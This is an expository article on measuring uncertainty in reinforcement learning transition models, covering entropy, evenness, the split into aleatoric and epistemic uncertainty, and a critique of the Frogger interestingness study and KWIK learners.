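# Quantifying uncertainty in learned transition models for reinforcement learning agents

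## Learned transition models and the spread of their predictions

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment to collect as much reward as possible. Some agents also learn a transition model, which estimates how probable each next state is given the current state and an action. The agent can use this model to predict the result of an action before taking it, and to estimate how far to trust that prediction. That estimate usually starts from dispersion, which is how widely the predicted distribution spreads over possible next states. Dispersion alone is ambiguous, since a prediction can be wide either because the environment is random or because the agent has seen too little of it.

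The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) define in *Decision-making under uncertainty* as a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives a probability distribution over next states for each state-action pair. The usual notation is P(s'|s,a), the probability of next state s' after action a in state s. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Researchers often call a learned transition model a world model, especially when it is a neural network that the agent uses to simulate the results of its actions. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning researchers tend to reserve the term for a learned transition function paired with a reward predictor, while other fields apply it to general-purpose simulators.

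### Estimating the model

A small wheeled robot drives along a slippery corridor of numbered floor tiles. Its state is the tile it stands on, and its actions are "forward" and "back". The robot has tried "forward" ten times on tile 4. It reached tile 5 seven times, spun its wheels and stayed on tile 4 twice, and slid to tile 6 once.

The simplest transition model is a table of such counts. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write the estimate as

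P̂(s'|s,a) = n(s,a,s') / n(s,a)

where n(s,a) is the number of times the agent took action a in state s, and n(s,a,s') is the number of those times that it then arrived in s'. For the robot on tile 4 the estimates are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. This ratio is the maximum likelihood estimate, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it converges to the true probabilities as the number of samples grows without limit. With few samples it can be far off. Count tables still serve as a baseline in current research, for example in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), where the table was weak with 10 recorded episodes and the researchers ran it again with 1,000 to see what more data would do for it.

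A table also needs the same state to come up repeatedly. A robot that measures its position in fractions of a millimetre almost never visits the same state twice, so its counts stay at zero or one. The common remedy is a neural network that takes the state and action as input and outputs two numbers for each component of the next state, a mean μ and a variance σ². Together they define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

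½ ln σ² + (s' − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term penalises a wide prediction, and the second penalises error, more heavily when the prediction was narrow. The loss is therefore lowest when σ² matches the typical squared error on similar inputs. A network that outputs a single next state and trains on squared error learns to predict the average outcome, with no spread. For that reason, the survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recommends modelling the entire distribution wherever transitions are random.

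### Measures of dispersion

Shannon entropy is the most common measure for a finite set of outcomes:

H = −Σ p(s') log₂ p(s')

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when all K outcomes are equally likely. For the robot's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.16 bits.

Evenness is entropy divided by that maximum, so it always lies between 0 and 1. It depends on which outcomes K counts, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing them. If K counts only the three outcomes the robot has observed, evenness here is 1.16 / 1.58 = 0.73. If the corridor has 50 tiles and K counts all of them, the same data give 0.20.

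Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it can only be computed for numerical outcomes. The robot's next position has a mean of 4.9 and a variance of 0.29 square tiles. When the state has several numerical components, the variance becomes a covariance matrix, which *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) reduces to one number, the logarithm of its determinant.

For a Gaussian the entropy depends on the variance alone:

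H = ½ ln(2πeσ²)

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of one tile has an entropy of 1.42 nats, and one with a standard deviation of a tenth of a tile has an entropy of −0.88 nats. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, and it changes with the unit of length. It also has no upper limit, so a Gaussian has no natural evenness.

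Each of these measures leaves something out. Entropy does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) points out that entropy stays the same under any relabelling of the outcomes. If the robot's one long slide had ended on tile 40 instead of tile 6, the entropy would still be 1.16 bits, but the variance would rise from 0.29 to about 112.

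Variance measures how far outcomes spread around their mean, but not whether they form one cluster or several. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) uses a test problem in which the outcome is 10 sin(x) or 10 cos(x) with equal chance, plus noise of variance 1. At x = 0 the outcomes cluster around 0 and around 10. A single Gaussian fitted to them has mean 5 and variance 26, so it assigns the highest probability density to outcomes near 5, which almost never occur.

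These formulas also have no term for consequences, so every figure above would stay the same if a staircase began at tile 6. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) explains why by starting from the decision and defining uncertainty as the loss an agent expects even when it takes the best action available under its beliefs. This definition yields variance when the task is to name one number and the loss is squared error, and entropy when the task is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. A robot whose main loss comes from falling downstairs has a different loss function, so in principle it needs a different measure.

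Entropy, evenness and variance also don't reflect the number of observations. They are the same for 10 attempts as for 1,000 if the outcomes occur in the same proportions. After a single attempt, the count table assigns probability 1 to whatever happened, so the entropy is zero, which indicates complete certainty when the robot has the least evidence.

### Chance and ignorance

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times and gets 500 heads. A second coin, which may be bent, has never been tossed. The sensible prediction for the next toss of either coin is 50/50. Both predictions have an entropy of 1 bit, an evenness of 1, and a variance of 0.25 if heads counts as 1 and tails as 0.

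The uncertainty about the first coin is almost entirely aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the process and more data will not remove it. Much of the uncertainty about the second coin is epistemic. It comes from lack of knowledge, so tossing the coin would reduce it, though each additional toss helps less. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the error in an estimated bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses, so going from 10 tosses to 1,000 cuts the error tenfold, while the next 1,000 cut it only by a factor of 1.41.

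Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give a purer example of ignorance. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about a coin toss, but a dictionary can settle the matter. They concede that the distinction between ignorance and chance may be irrelevant to an agent that has to act immediately. It matters when the agent can refuse, delay, or get more information. A robot that is unsure which tile it will land on because the floor is slippery gains little by asking a person, but one that is unsure because it has never driven on this floor may gain a great deal.

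### Two ways to split the total

Both standard methods of separating the two kinds of uncertainty need more than one model. The models may be separately trained networks or samples from a Bayesian posterior, which is a probability distribution over the model's parameters given the data. In either case, the spread of each model's predictions represents chance, while disagreement between the models represents ignorance.

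The law of total variance splits the variance of the combined prediction:

Var(s') = Var over models of μₘ + average over models of σ²ₘ

The first term on the right is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. Suppose two equally weighted models predict how far the robot will roll, in centimetres. Model A predicts a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, and model B predicts a mean of 16 and a variance of 7. The two means average 13, and each lies 3 away from that average, so the epistemic term is 3² = 9. The aleatoric term is the average of the two variances, which is 4. The total variance is 9 + 4 = 13.

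The second decomposition does the same for entropy:

H(average prediction) = average over models of H(prediction of model m) + I(s'; m)

The last term is the mutual information between the next state and the identity of the model. It measures how much observing the next state is expected to reduce uncertainty about which model is right. When the models agree, the term is zero because the outcome gives no evidence for one model over another. Suppose model A gives probability 0.9 to "moves" and 0.1 to "stays", and model B gives the reverse. Their average is 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each model has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

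The table sets these results beside cases with the same totals in which the two models agree.

| Two-model prediction | Total | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance: means 10 and 16, variances 1 and 7 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Distance: both mean 13, variance 13 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Moves or stays: 0.9 and 0.1 for "moves" | 1 bit | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Moves or stays: both 0.5 for "moves" | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |

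In *EUBRL*, Ma and Lee (2025) write both epistemic terms for a transition model as scores for a single state-action pair. Depeweg and colleagues had earlier tested the split on learned transitions. One test, wet-chicken, is a two-dimensional problem in which an agent that crosses the edge at y = 5 returns to y = 0. They trained a model on 7,500 random transitions. The data were thinnest in the bottom right corner, but the epistemic term peaked in the top right, near the edge where the motion is hardest to learn. Total entropy did not show this. Using the epistemic term to choose which data to collect next led to a better model than using total entropy, with a test log-likelihood of 1.18 against 0.57 (higher is better).

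They also trained policies with separate penalties on the two kinds of risk. On a simulated industrial plant, penalising only epistemic risk gave the best balance between running cost and model bias, the gap between predicted and actual cost. On a wind turbine simulator, the best policies were also penalised for aleatoric risk, because turbulence strongly affects cost there. Neither approach is possible with an estimate of only the total risk.

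### The dispute over the split

The decompositions are correct as mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether the terms deserve the names "aleatoric" and "epistemic".

Wimmer and colleagues represented complete ignorance about a coin by giving every possible bias from 0 to 1 equal weight, and computed an aleatoric term of 0.72 bits and an epistemic term, the mutual information, of 0.28 bits. An agent that knows nothing about the coin thus attributes most of its uncertainty to chance. The epistemic term reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the coin is certain to be either two-headed or two-tailed, with both equally likely, although the agent then knows more about the coin. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance. The formula does correctly answer a narrower question, which is how much uncertainty about the next toss would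 remain on average if someone revealed the coin's true bias. But the answer of 0.72 bits is the agent's forecast of the coin's randomness and may be far from the actual randomness, which could be zero.

Using variance fixes some of these problems. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits variance into epistemic and aleatoric parts because mutual information lacks several properties that researchers want in a measure of ignorance. One such property is that the measure stays the same when a belief shifts its centre but keeps its spread, which is true of variance. For the unopened coin, however, the epistemic part is 1/12 and the aleatoric part is 1/6, so this split still attributes two thirds of the total to chance.

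Experiments with image classifiers show the same leakage. If the aleatoric estimate measured noise in the data, it should depend little on the number of training examples. When Wimmer and colleagues enlarged the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell in three of four cases. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi and colleagues measured how similarly the two estimates rank images, and later work cites their results as evidence of strong correlation. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites a further finding that aleatoric scores detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic scores did, and that epistemic scores predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as aleatoric scores did.

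Part of the cause is that researchers can train only a few models. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) showed that with N models the two terms cannot vary independently once the aleatoric term falls below log(2)/N, which is 0.2 bits for five models. They proved this limit for two possible outcomes and supported it with simulations for more than two. If one model is certain that the robot moves and another gives that outcome a probability of 0.9, the aleatoric term is 0.23 bits and the epistemic term only 0.05, even though the first model's prediction has no uncertainty. Confident predictions mostly have aleatoric terms below the limit. In their experiments, the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20% for the largest networks, and adding more models raised it.

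A different objection is to describing epistemic uncertainty as "reducible". Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all training examples come from one place, where labels are fair coin flips, while the label at a second place equals a hidden bit. Under the mutual information measure, all the uncertainty about the second place counts as epistemic. More data from the first place never reduces it, but a single observation at the second removes it. This problem can arise in reinforcement learning because an agent's policy determines where its data come from. If the corridor robot never enters the side passage, it will not learn whether the passage is blocked, even after another million steps in the corridor. Young also proves that disagreement among separately trained networks can shrink to zero while ignorance persists, or can reflect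 little more than their random initialisation.

The boundary also depends on how the state is described. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, where someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. Similarly, if the robot had a sensor for wet patches, some of its slips would no longer be random.

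The most useful interpretation of these results comes from Bickford Smith and colleagues, who treat the standard terms as estimates, based on limited data, of how much uncertainty would remain after unlimited data. They show that these estimates can be badly wrong even in very simple problems. They also found that mutual information was a better guide than total entropy to which data to collect next, which agrees with the wet-chicken result. The evidence supports using the epistemic term to rank situations by how much an agent stands to learn, but it gives little support for treating a value such as "0.28 bits epistemic" as a measurement of the agent's ignorance.

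### Three questions for any uncertainty score

An agent's uncertainty score may be the entropy of one model's prediction, the disagreement among several models, or a count of past visits. These measures differ in whether they can be used to distinguish the model's lack of knowledge from randomness in the environment.

Each formula above scores one state-action pair, but a person usually wants to know about a situation or a plan, so the system must combine scores. Sequeira and Gervasio average over the states that share a feature, such as a car to the north. Other systems add up scores along a rollout, a sequence of states that the model predicts from its own earlier predictions. An average can hide one dangerous pair among many harmless ones, and a sum grows with the length of the plan.

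In the last step, the agent acts on the score. It may report its confidence, switch to a safe action or hand control to a person, and somebody has to set a threshold for each response. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that a model's uncertainty alone does not reliably indicate whether to trust the model. The score has to be checked against the observed prediction error, which is the gap between what the model predicted and what then happened.

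## Frogger: normalised entropy from a table of counts

In the video game Frogger, the player guides frogs across a busy road and then a river. Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents to play it and computed evenness from a table of each agent's past transitions. They wanted to explain the agents to people, because someone deciding whether to give an agent a task needs to know where it does well and where it fails, and an agent that has learned by trial and error usually cannot explain its choices. Their framework, which appeared in 2019 and in journal form in 2020, searches an agent's history of play for "interestingness elements", their term for situations that may help a person understand its behaviour. These include transitions that are hard to predict, rare situations, and situations in which the agent often switches between actions.

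### The game and the three agents

Each frog starts on a strip of grass at the bottom of the screen. It has to cross the road and a second strip of grass, then jump from log to log across the river to reach a lilypad. The agent has four actions, which move the frog 40 pixels north, south, east or west. Once two frogs are on lilypads, the next level starts, with faster cars and logs. The agent has three lives and loses one when a car hits the frog, the frog jumps into the river or rides a log off the screen, or the level's 100 moves run out.

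The agents received four features, one for each direction, instead of the screen image. Each feature had one of six values: empty, water, car, log, lilypad or bounds (the edge of the playing area). One observation might be "car to the north, empty to the south, empty to the east, bounds to the west". There are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible combinations. An observation leaves out the speed of the cars, the current level and the exact position of everything. The framework still treats it as the state, so each row of the transition table belongs to one observation and one action.

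Sequeira and Gervasio deliberately gave the agents different strengths and flaws. The optimized agent sees cars at a moderate distance, which they tuned for good play. The high-vision agent sees cars two to three times as far away, to simulate a badly calibrated sensor. The fear-water agent sees as far as the optimized agent, but it loses 10,000 points when it dies in the river, twice what it earns for reaching a lilypad.

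| | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range for cars in the frog's own lane (pixels) | 60 | 140 | 60 |
| Range for cars in the lanes above and below (pixels) | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| Reward for a death in the river | −200 | −200 | −10,000 |
| Mean level reached | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean lives lost per game | 1.73 | 2.16 | 3.00 |

All three agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each observation without needing a transition model. Each agent trained on 2,000 games and was tested on another 2,000. The transition table was recorded separately, and no agent used it to choose moves.

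The high-vision agent was too cautious. Cars hit it less often than they hit the others, but it ran out of moves 3,027 times in the test games, compared with 14 times for the optimized agent. The fear-water agent never reached a lilypad and lost all three lives in every test game to cars or the move limit.

### Evenness for one pair

Suppose an agent has moved north ten times from the same observation. Three different observations followed, one of them five times, one three times and one twice. The estimated probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the entropy in nats is

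0.5 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 1.03

Evenness is this figure divided by ln N. If N is the number of different observations that followed, which is 3, the evenness is 1.03 / 1.10 = 0.94. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter because it cancels in the division. The maximum is 1, so on this scale the move is almost as unpredictable as it could be.

The paper does not specify N for transitions, although the score depends on it.

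### A score for a feature

Sequeira and Gervasio score a feature, such as a car to the north, by averaging evenness over all observations in which the feature is active. The definition does not specify how to combine the four actions. Moving south may be predictable where moving north is not, so the invented example here covers only moving north, in three observations that include a car to the north.

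| Other three features | Counts of what followed | Visits | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All empty | 5, 3, 2 | 10 | 0.94 |
| Car to the east, the others empty | 882, 18 | 900 | 0.14 |
| Bounds to the west, the others empty | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The feature's score is (0.94 + 0.14 + 0) / 3 = 0.36, which gives each observation equal weight, however often it occurred. Weighting by visits would lower it to 0.15, because the second observation accounts for almost all of the agent's experience. Both averages are valid, the first over the kinds of situation with a car to the north and the second over the moments the agent spent in them.

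The zero in the third row lowers the average from 0.54 to 0.36. This effect is too large, because the agent made that move only once and has almost no evidence about the result.

The average also does not isolate the effect of the car. Every observation has four active features, so the 0.94 in the first row counts equally towards "empty to the south", "empty to the east" and "empty to the west". A high score for a feature shows that the agent's transitions are hard to predict when that feature is present. Determining whether the feature is the reason requires a method for attributing a score to individual features.

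### Which transitions were uncertain

The published results for transitions are counts of individual pairs, not feature scores. Sequeira and Gervasio classed a pair as uncertain if its evenness was at least 0.9, and found 9 such pairs for the optimized agent, 20 for the high-vision agent and 5 for the fear-water agent. They classed a pair as certain if its evenness was at most 0.03, and found 25, 26 and 3 such pairs for the same agents, respectively.

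The fear-water agent's low figures partly reflect how little of the game it saw. It met 194 different observations, while the optimized agent met 348 and the high-vision agent 390. With four actions per observation, the maximum numbers of observation-action pairs are 776, 1,392 and 1,560. Uncertain pairs make up about 0.6% of that maximum for both the fear-water and optimized agents, and 1.3% for the high-vision agent. The high-vision agent therefore stands out, but the counts are small and there is no measure of how much they would vary if the agents were trained again.

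Surprisingly, the agent with the longest range has the least predictable transitions. Sequeira and Gervasio explain that its uncertain pairs occur on the road near the left border, when the feature for north is "empty" and the frog moves north. In most lanes, cars travel from left to right, so they enter the screen at this border. Cars that are still off the screen do not appear in the observation, whatever the agent's range, so the frog sometimes moves into a lane that looked empty and where a car has just arrived. The optimized agent's most uncertain situations were also on the road near the borders, with cars hemming the frog in.

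Little of this spread has to come from chance. The frog's own moves are deterministic, and the only randomness the paper describes in the game itself is in the timing of the logs, which changes from game to game. Much of the spread seems to come from what the four features leave out, such as where the next car is and how fast the current level runs. The agent can't distinguish the effects of these missing details from randomness.

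A better sensor might remove some of this uncertainty, as with the corridor robot's wet patches. For example, a fifth feature could record the time since the last car entered each lane. Another million games with the same four features would change little. We can't tell from evenness whether the agent needs more practice or a better sensor.

Hidden causes also make the table depend on how the agent plays. An agent that often reaches level 5 records many transitions with fast cars, while one that never leaves level 1 records only slow ones, and both sets go into the same rows. The tables also mix early training games, in which the agents tried actions more or less at random, with test games, in which they mostly chose the action they rated best. Sequeira and Gervasio accept this, and describe their purpose as analysing one particular history of interaction rather than the accuracy of the model.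 That is reasonable for explaining what an agent has experienced, but a weaker basis for predicting what will happen to it once its behaviour has changed.

The high-vision agent did respond to the border by learning to avoid the left side of the road. It crossed on the right and then jumped mostly onto logs on the right side of the river, so its rarest observations were on logs near the left border.

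### The choice of N

The formula in the paper defines N as the number of elements in the set over which the probabilities run. For a choice among four actions, N is 4. For transitions the set is, read literally, all possible observations, so N would be 1,296. The score for the counts 5, 3 and 2 depends heavily on this choice:

| N | What it would count | Evenness of 5, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Observations that followed this pair | 0.94 |
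| 6 | The same, plus three that are possible but have not yet occurred | 0.57 |
| 1,296 | All combinations of the four features | 0.14 |

The literal reading does not fit the published results. The high-vision agent met 390 different observations in its whole history. Even if all 390 had followed a single pair equally often, the evenness with N = 1,296 would be ln 390 / ln 1,296 = 0.83, yet the paper reports 20 pairs at or above 0.9 for this agent. The full set may be larger than 1,296, since the paper gives the agent's 390 observations as a coverage of 0.09, which implies about 4,300 possible observations. The highest possible evenness would then be 0.71.

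N could instead be the number of observations the agent had seen anywhere in the game. A score of 0.9 would then require at least 215 of the high-vision agent's 390 observations to follow from a single move, which is hard to believe for a frog that moves 40 pixels at a time.

N is most likely the number of different observations that followed the pair in question, as in the hand calculation. This would also fit the measure's origin in ecology, where evenness describes how equally a community is divided among the species found in it. In *IxDRL*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2023) call the same formula by its ecological name, Pielou's evenness index, but they apply it to action choices and score the environment's randomness by another method. Because this reading of N is inferred from the numbers, anyone who wants to reuse the thresholds of 0.03 and 0.9 should take N from the source code of SRI International's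 *Interestingness XRL*, the public library for the framework, which includes the Frogger agents and the script that analyses them.

If the inference is right, the scores can rank a pair as more certain than another that has lower entropy. Suppose one pair has two equally likely successors, and another has 20, one with probability 0.5 and the other 19 sharing the rest equally. The first has an entropy of 1 bit and an evenness of 1. The second has an entropy of 3.1 bits but an evenness of 0.72, so it ranks as more certain. Dividing by a different N for each pair removes information about how many things might happen next, which a person would want when comparing the pairs.

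N affects the lower threshold too. When a pair has two successors and N is 2, an evenness of 0.03 means that one of them follows about 99.7% of the time. With N = 1,296, the same threshold would admit a pair whose usual successor follows only 94.5% of the time. This difference, between one exception in 300 moves and one in 18, matters because an exception can be a fatal collision.

A simple remedy is to report the entropy itself or its exponential, which gives an effective number of outcomes. For the counts 5, 3 and 2, the exponential is e^1.03 = 2.8, slightly fewer than three equally likely outcomes. It does not depend on N, and for the two pairs just compared it is 2 and 8.7, the order most people would expect.

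### Pairs with few visits

No choice of N solves the problem in the third row of the feature example. A pair that the agent has tried once has zero entropy, as in any count table, and so appears perfectly certain. If N is the number of observed successors, the formula gives 0/0 for this pair, because ln 1 = 0, and the software has to assign a value, most naturally zero. With this N, a pair that the agent has tried twice can only score 0 or 1.

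| Counts of what followed | Visits | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 500, 500 | 1,000 | 1 |

The error shrinks quickly as visits accumulate. If two outcomes are equally likely, three visits will all give the same outcome a quarter of the time, and the state-action pair will look certain. With ten visits, the chance of this is 1 in 512. Rare outcomes take much longer to show up. An outcome with a probability of 1% has more than a one-in-three chance of being missing from the table after 100 visits.

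In Frogger the effect was probably modest, because the agents played thousands of games. Only 8 of the optimized agent's 348 observations occurred 150 times or fewer, compared with 20 of 390 for the high-vision agent and 35 of 194 for the fear-water agent. Observation-action pairs are rarer than observations, since a trained agent mostly repeats its preferred action, so some rows will have had few counts even where the observation was common. But the fear-water agent, which had the most rare observations, had only three certain pairs. It should have had many if single visits had produced many false certainties. The risk is greater early in training, or in a task with so many observations that most occur once or never.

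The table already records the number of visits to each state-action pair, which evenness leaves out. Sequeira and Gervasio use visit counts separately, to identify infrequent situations, and suggest that an agent could ask a person for guidance when it meets one. They do not combine visit counts and evenness into one score. A system that showed evenness to a person would need to show the number of visits beside it, or withhold the score until the pair had enough visits. Bayesian learners instead start from a prior distribution over outcomes, so a single visit moves their estimate only part of the way toward the observed outcome.

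### The user study

Sequeira and Gervasio's user study of the framework tested uncertainty about actions, not transitions. For each observation, they computed how evenly the agent had spread its choices over the four actions. An observation counted as certain if the agent nearly always chose the same action, and as uncertain if it chose several actions about equally often.

Uncertainty in an agent's choices differs from uncertainty in its transitions and ranks the agents differently, so a result about one can't be applied to the other. An agent may choose inconsistently in a predictable situation or consistently in an unpredictable one. With a threshold of 0.85 for uncertain choices, the fear-water agent had the most (14, against 13 for the high-vision agent and 8 for the optimized agent), although it had the fewest uncertain transitions. It had learned when to avoid cars, but its choices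 on the logs were very inconsistent.

The study recruited 82 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, and paid them $7.50 each. Participants read the rules of Frogger and answered five quiz questions about them. Sequeira and Gervasio excluded five people who got two or fewer right or who finished in under six minutes, which left 77 for analysis.

Each participant watched six of eleven sets of videos. A set showed the three agents, labelled "players", side by side in highlights of about five seconds each. The sets differed in how the software picked the highlights. One set had only moments when the agent's action was certain, one had only moments when it was uncertain, and one had half of each. Other sets used frequent and rare observations, or observations with high and low value. After each set, participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that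 each player "needs help to be better at the game". They also answered questions about the player's level, the areas where it spent its time and the areas where it needed practice.

The researchers checked the ratings against the number of lives each agent lost per game. They used two measures, each running from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (a complete mismatch). The first compares one agent's ratings with the lives it lost, after rescaling both. The second compares the three agents' relative ratings with their relative numbers of lives lost.

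| Highlights | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water | The three compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain actions only | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain actions only | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Half certain, half uncertain | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Half frequent, half rare observations | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

For the optimized agent, mixed highlights worked far better than either kind alone. People who saw only its uncertain moments tended to underrate it. For the high-vision agent, uncertain moments alone worked as well as the mixture, and certain moments alone did much worse. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that showing people only good or only bad moments can mislead them, and that examples from both extremes help them judge the agent more accurately.

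The case for mixing still holds, but less strongly than the second column suggests. In the last column, which compares how much help each of the three agents needs relative to the others, the certain moments alone gave the best match, at 0.02, and the mixture was slightly behind. The comparison with each agent's own losses also depends on the rescaling, because there is no set level at which a person should agree that a player "needs help" when it loses 1.73 lives a game. However, the mixture did well on both measures, while uncertain moments alone gave the worst match of these four sets in the last column.

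The fear-water agent's figures are close to 1 in every set. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute these poor results to behaviour so limited that no choice of highlights could bring out differences, but the measure itself may be a large part of the reason. The agent lost exactly three lives in every test game, so its losses have no spread, while people's ratings always have some. The distance between two such distributions is close to the maximum wherever their centres lie, so a score of 0.99 is weak evidence that participants misjudged the agent.

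Participants' confidence in their answers did not differ significantly between the sets, so those who saw the less helpful highlights had little sense that they were worse informed. Highlights that mixed frequent and rare observations did about as well as those that mixed certain and uncertain actions. This is a further reason to use visit counts in explanations, although this result too is about choosing video clips. No participant saw an evenness score or had to decide whether to trust a particular move.

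### Expressing confidence and asking for help

In an appendix, Sequeira and Gervasio propose that an agent could use its transition scores while it plays, either to express its confidence in the result of an action or to ask a person for help in a very uncertain situation. An earlier paper on the framework, *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection* (Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio, 2019), had already suggested using such scores to find the circumstances in which an agent might need a user's advice. The Frogger experiments tested neither proposal.

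A test would have to start with observed prediction error. If the agent always predicts the most frequent successor, its expected error rate for the counts 5, 3 and 2 is 50%. Two equally likely successors also give 50%, and ten give 90%, but evenness is 1 for both two and ten if N is the number of observed successors. So evenness would be only a rough guide to the error rate, even with unlimited data. The paper doesn't compare evenness with observed error, although the experiment produced the records needed to do so. The evenness scores could have come from a table built from the 2,000 training games, and the error rate at each level of evenness could have come from the 2,000 test games.

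It does report the average error in the agents' value estimates, which is a different kind of error. This was 270 for the optimized agent, 196 for the high-vision agent and 30 for the fear-water agent. The fear-water agent played worst but had the smallest error because it had learned to avoid the river, and so rarely met the large rewards and penalties that make values hard to estimate. The order also differs from that of the uncertain transitions, where the high-vision agent came first. If the agents used low value error as a sign of competence, the fear-water agent would be the most confident of the three.

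A request for help also needs a threshold. The value of 0.9 was used to select pairs for a list, and was not set by weighing the disruption of a question against the harm of losing a life. At that threshold, the high-vision agent would ask for help in 20 of its pairs, but the number of interruptions per game would depend on how often those pairs came up.

A person who can see the whole screen knows how far away each car is and how fast it moves, so their answer could often resolve uncertainty that comes from the agent's four coarse features. They would be less help near the left border, because the next car is off the screen for them too. They might still advise the frog to cross further to the right, which the high-vision agent had already learned to do.

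## Count-based learners that answer "I don't know"

Evenness does not measure how many times the agent has tried a state-action pair. An older family of algorithms, developed mainly to help agents explore, treats a pair as unknown until the agent has tried it often enough for a statistical guarantee.

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) set out the general rules for such a learner in *Knows What It Knows* (KWIK). The learner receives a set of hypotheses, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. At each step the environment selects an input, possibly adversarially. The learner must either predict a value within ε of the truth or return "I don't know", in which case it observes an outcome. A run fails if any prediction is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay below a fixed bound, so the learner can't succeed by never predicting.

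The rules allow awkward inputs because an agent's own actions determine what it sees next. Li and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that repeatedly travels along one of three paths. Each edge has three binary features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, but the agent doesn't know the weights. The top path costs 12 and the middle path 13. On its first trip, the agent takes the middle path and crosses four edges with features (1, 1, 1), at a cost of 3 each, and one with features (1, 0, 0), at a cost of 1. A weight of 1 for every feature fits these data perfectly but predicts a cost of 14 for both other paths, so an agent that relies on these weights will take the middle path forever.

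A KWIK learner instead checks which costs the data determine. The top path includes edges with the feature vector (0, 0, 1), which no combination of the two observed feature vectors can produce, so the learner returns "I don't know" for those edges. If the agent provisionally assumes that they have zero cost, it takes the top path on its second trip and finds the lowest-cost route.

When there are finitely many hypotheses and observations are noiseless, the learner can keep every hypothesis that fits the data so far. It predicts when they all agree and returns "I don't know" when they don't. The outcome observed after each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis. Mutual information is also based on disagreement among hypotheses.

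Banning mistakes can force a learner to answer "I don't know" many times. Suppose it must learn a rule of the form "all of these conditions hold" over n yes-or-no variables. A learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" a number of times that grows as 2^(n/2). With 40 variables, that means at most 41 mistakes or on the order of a million "I don't know" answers.

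### From one coin to a transition table

Transitions are often random, so a single observation settles little. For this case Li and colleagues use a coin with an unknown probability of heads, p. The learner returns "I don't know" for the first T tosses and then predicts the observed frequency, p̂. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this frequency is far from p:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Tε²)

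Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for T gives

T = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, this is 50 × ln 40 = 184.4, so the learner needs 185 tosses. Halving the error to 0.05 raises the number to 738. Cutting the failure probability to 0.01 instead raises it only to 265.

The formula does not contain p, so a fair coin and a two-headed coin both become known after 185 tosses. The threshold detects only a lack of data. "Known" means that the probability has been learned, and an agent that has learned that a transition is 50/50 will still predict the wrong next state half the time. Anyone who wants to know how often an action will go as predicted therefore needs the estimated probabilities as well as the "known" flag.

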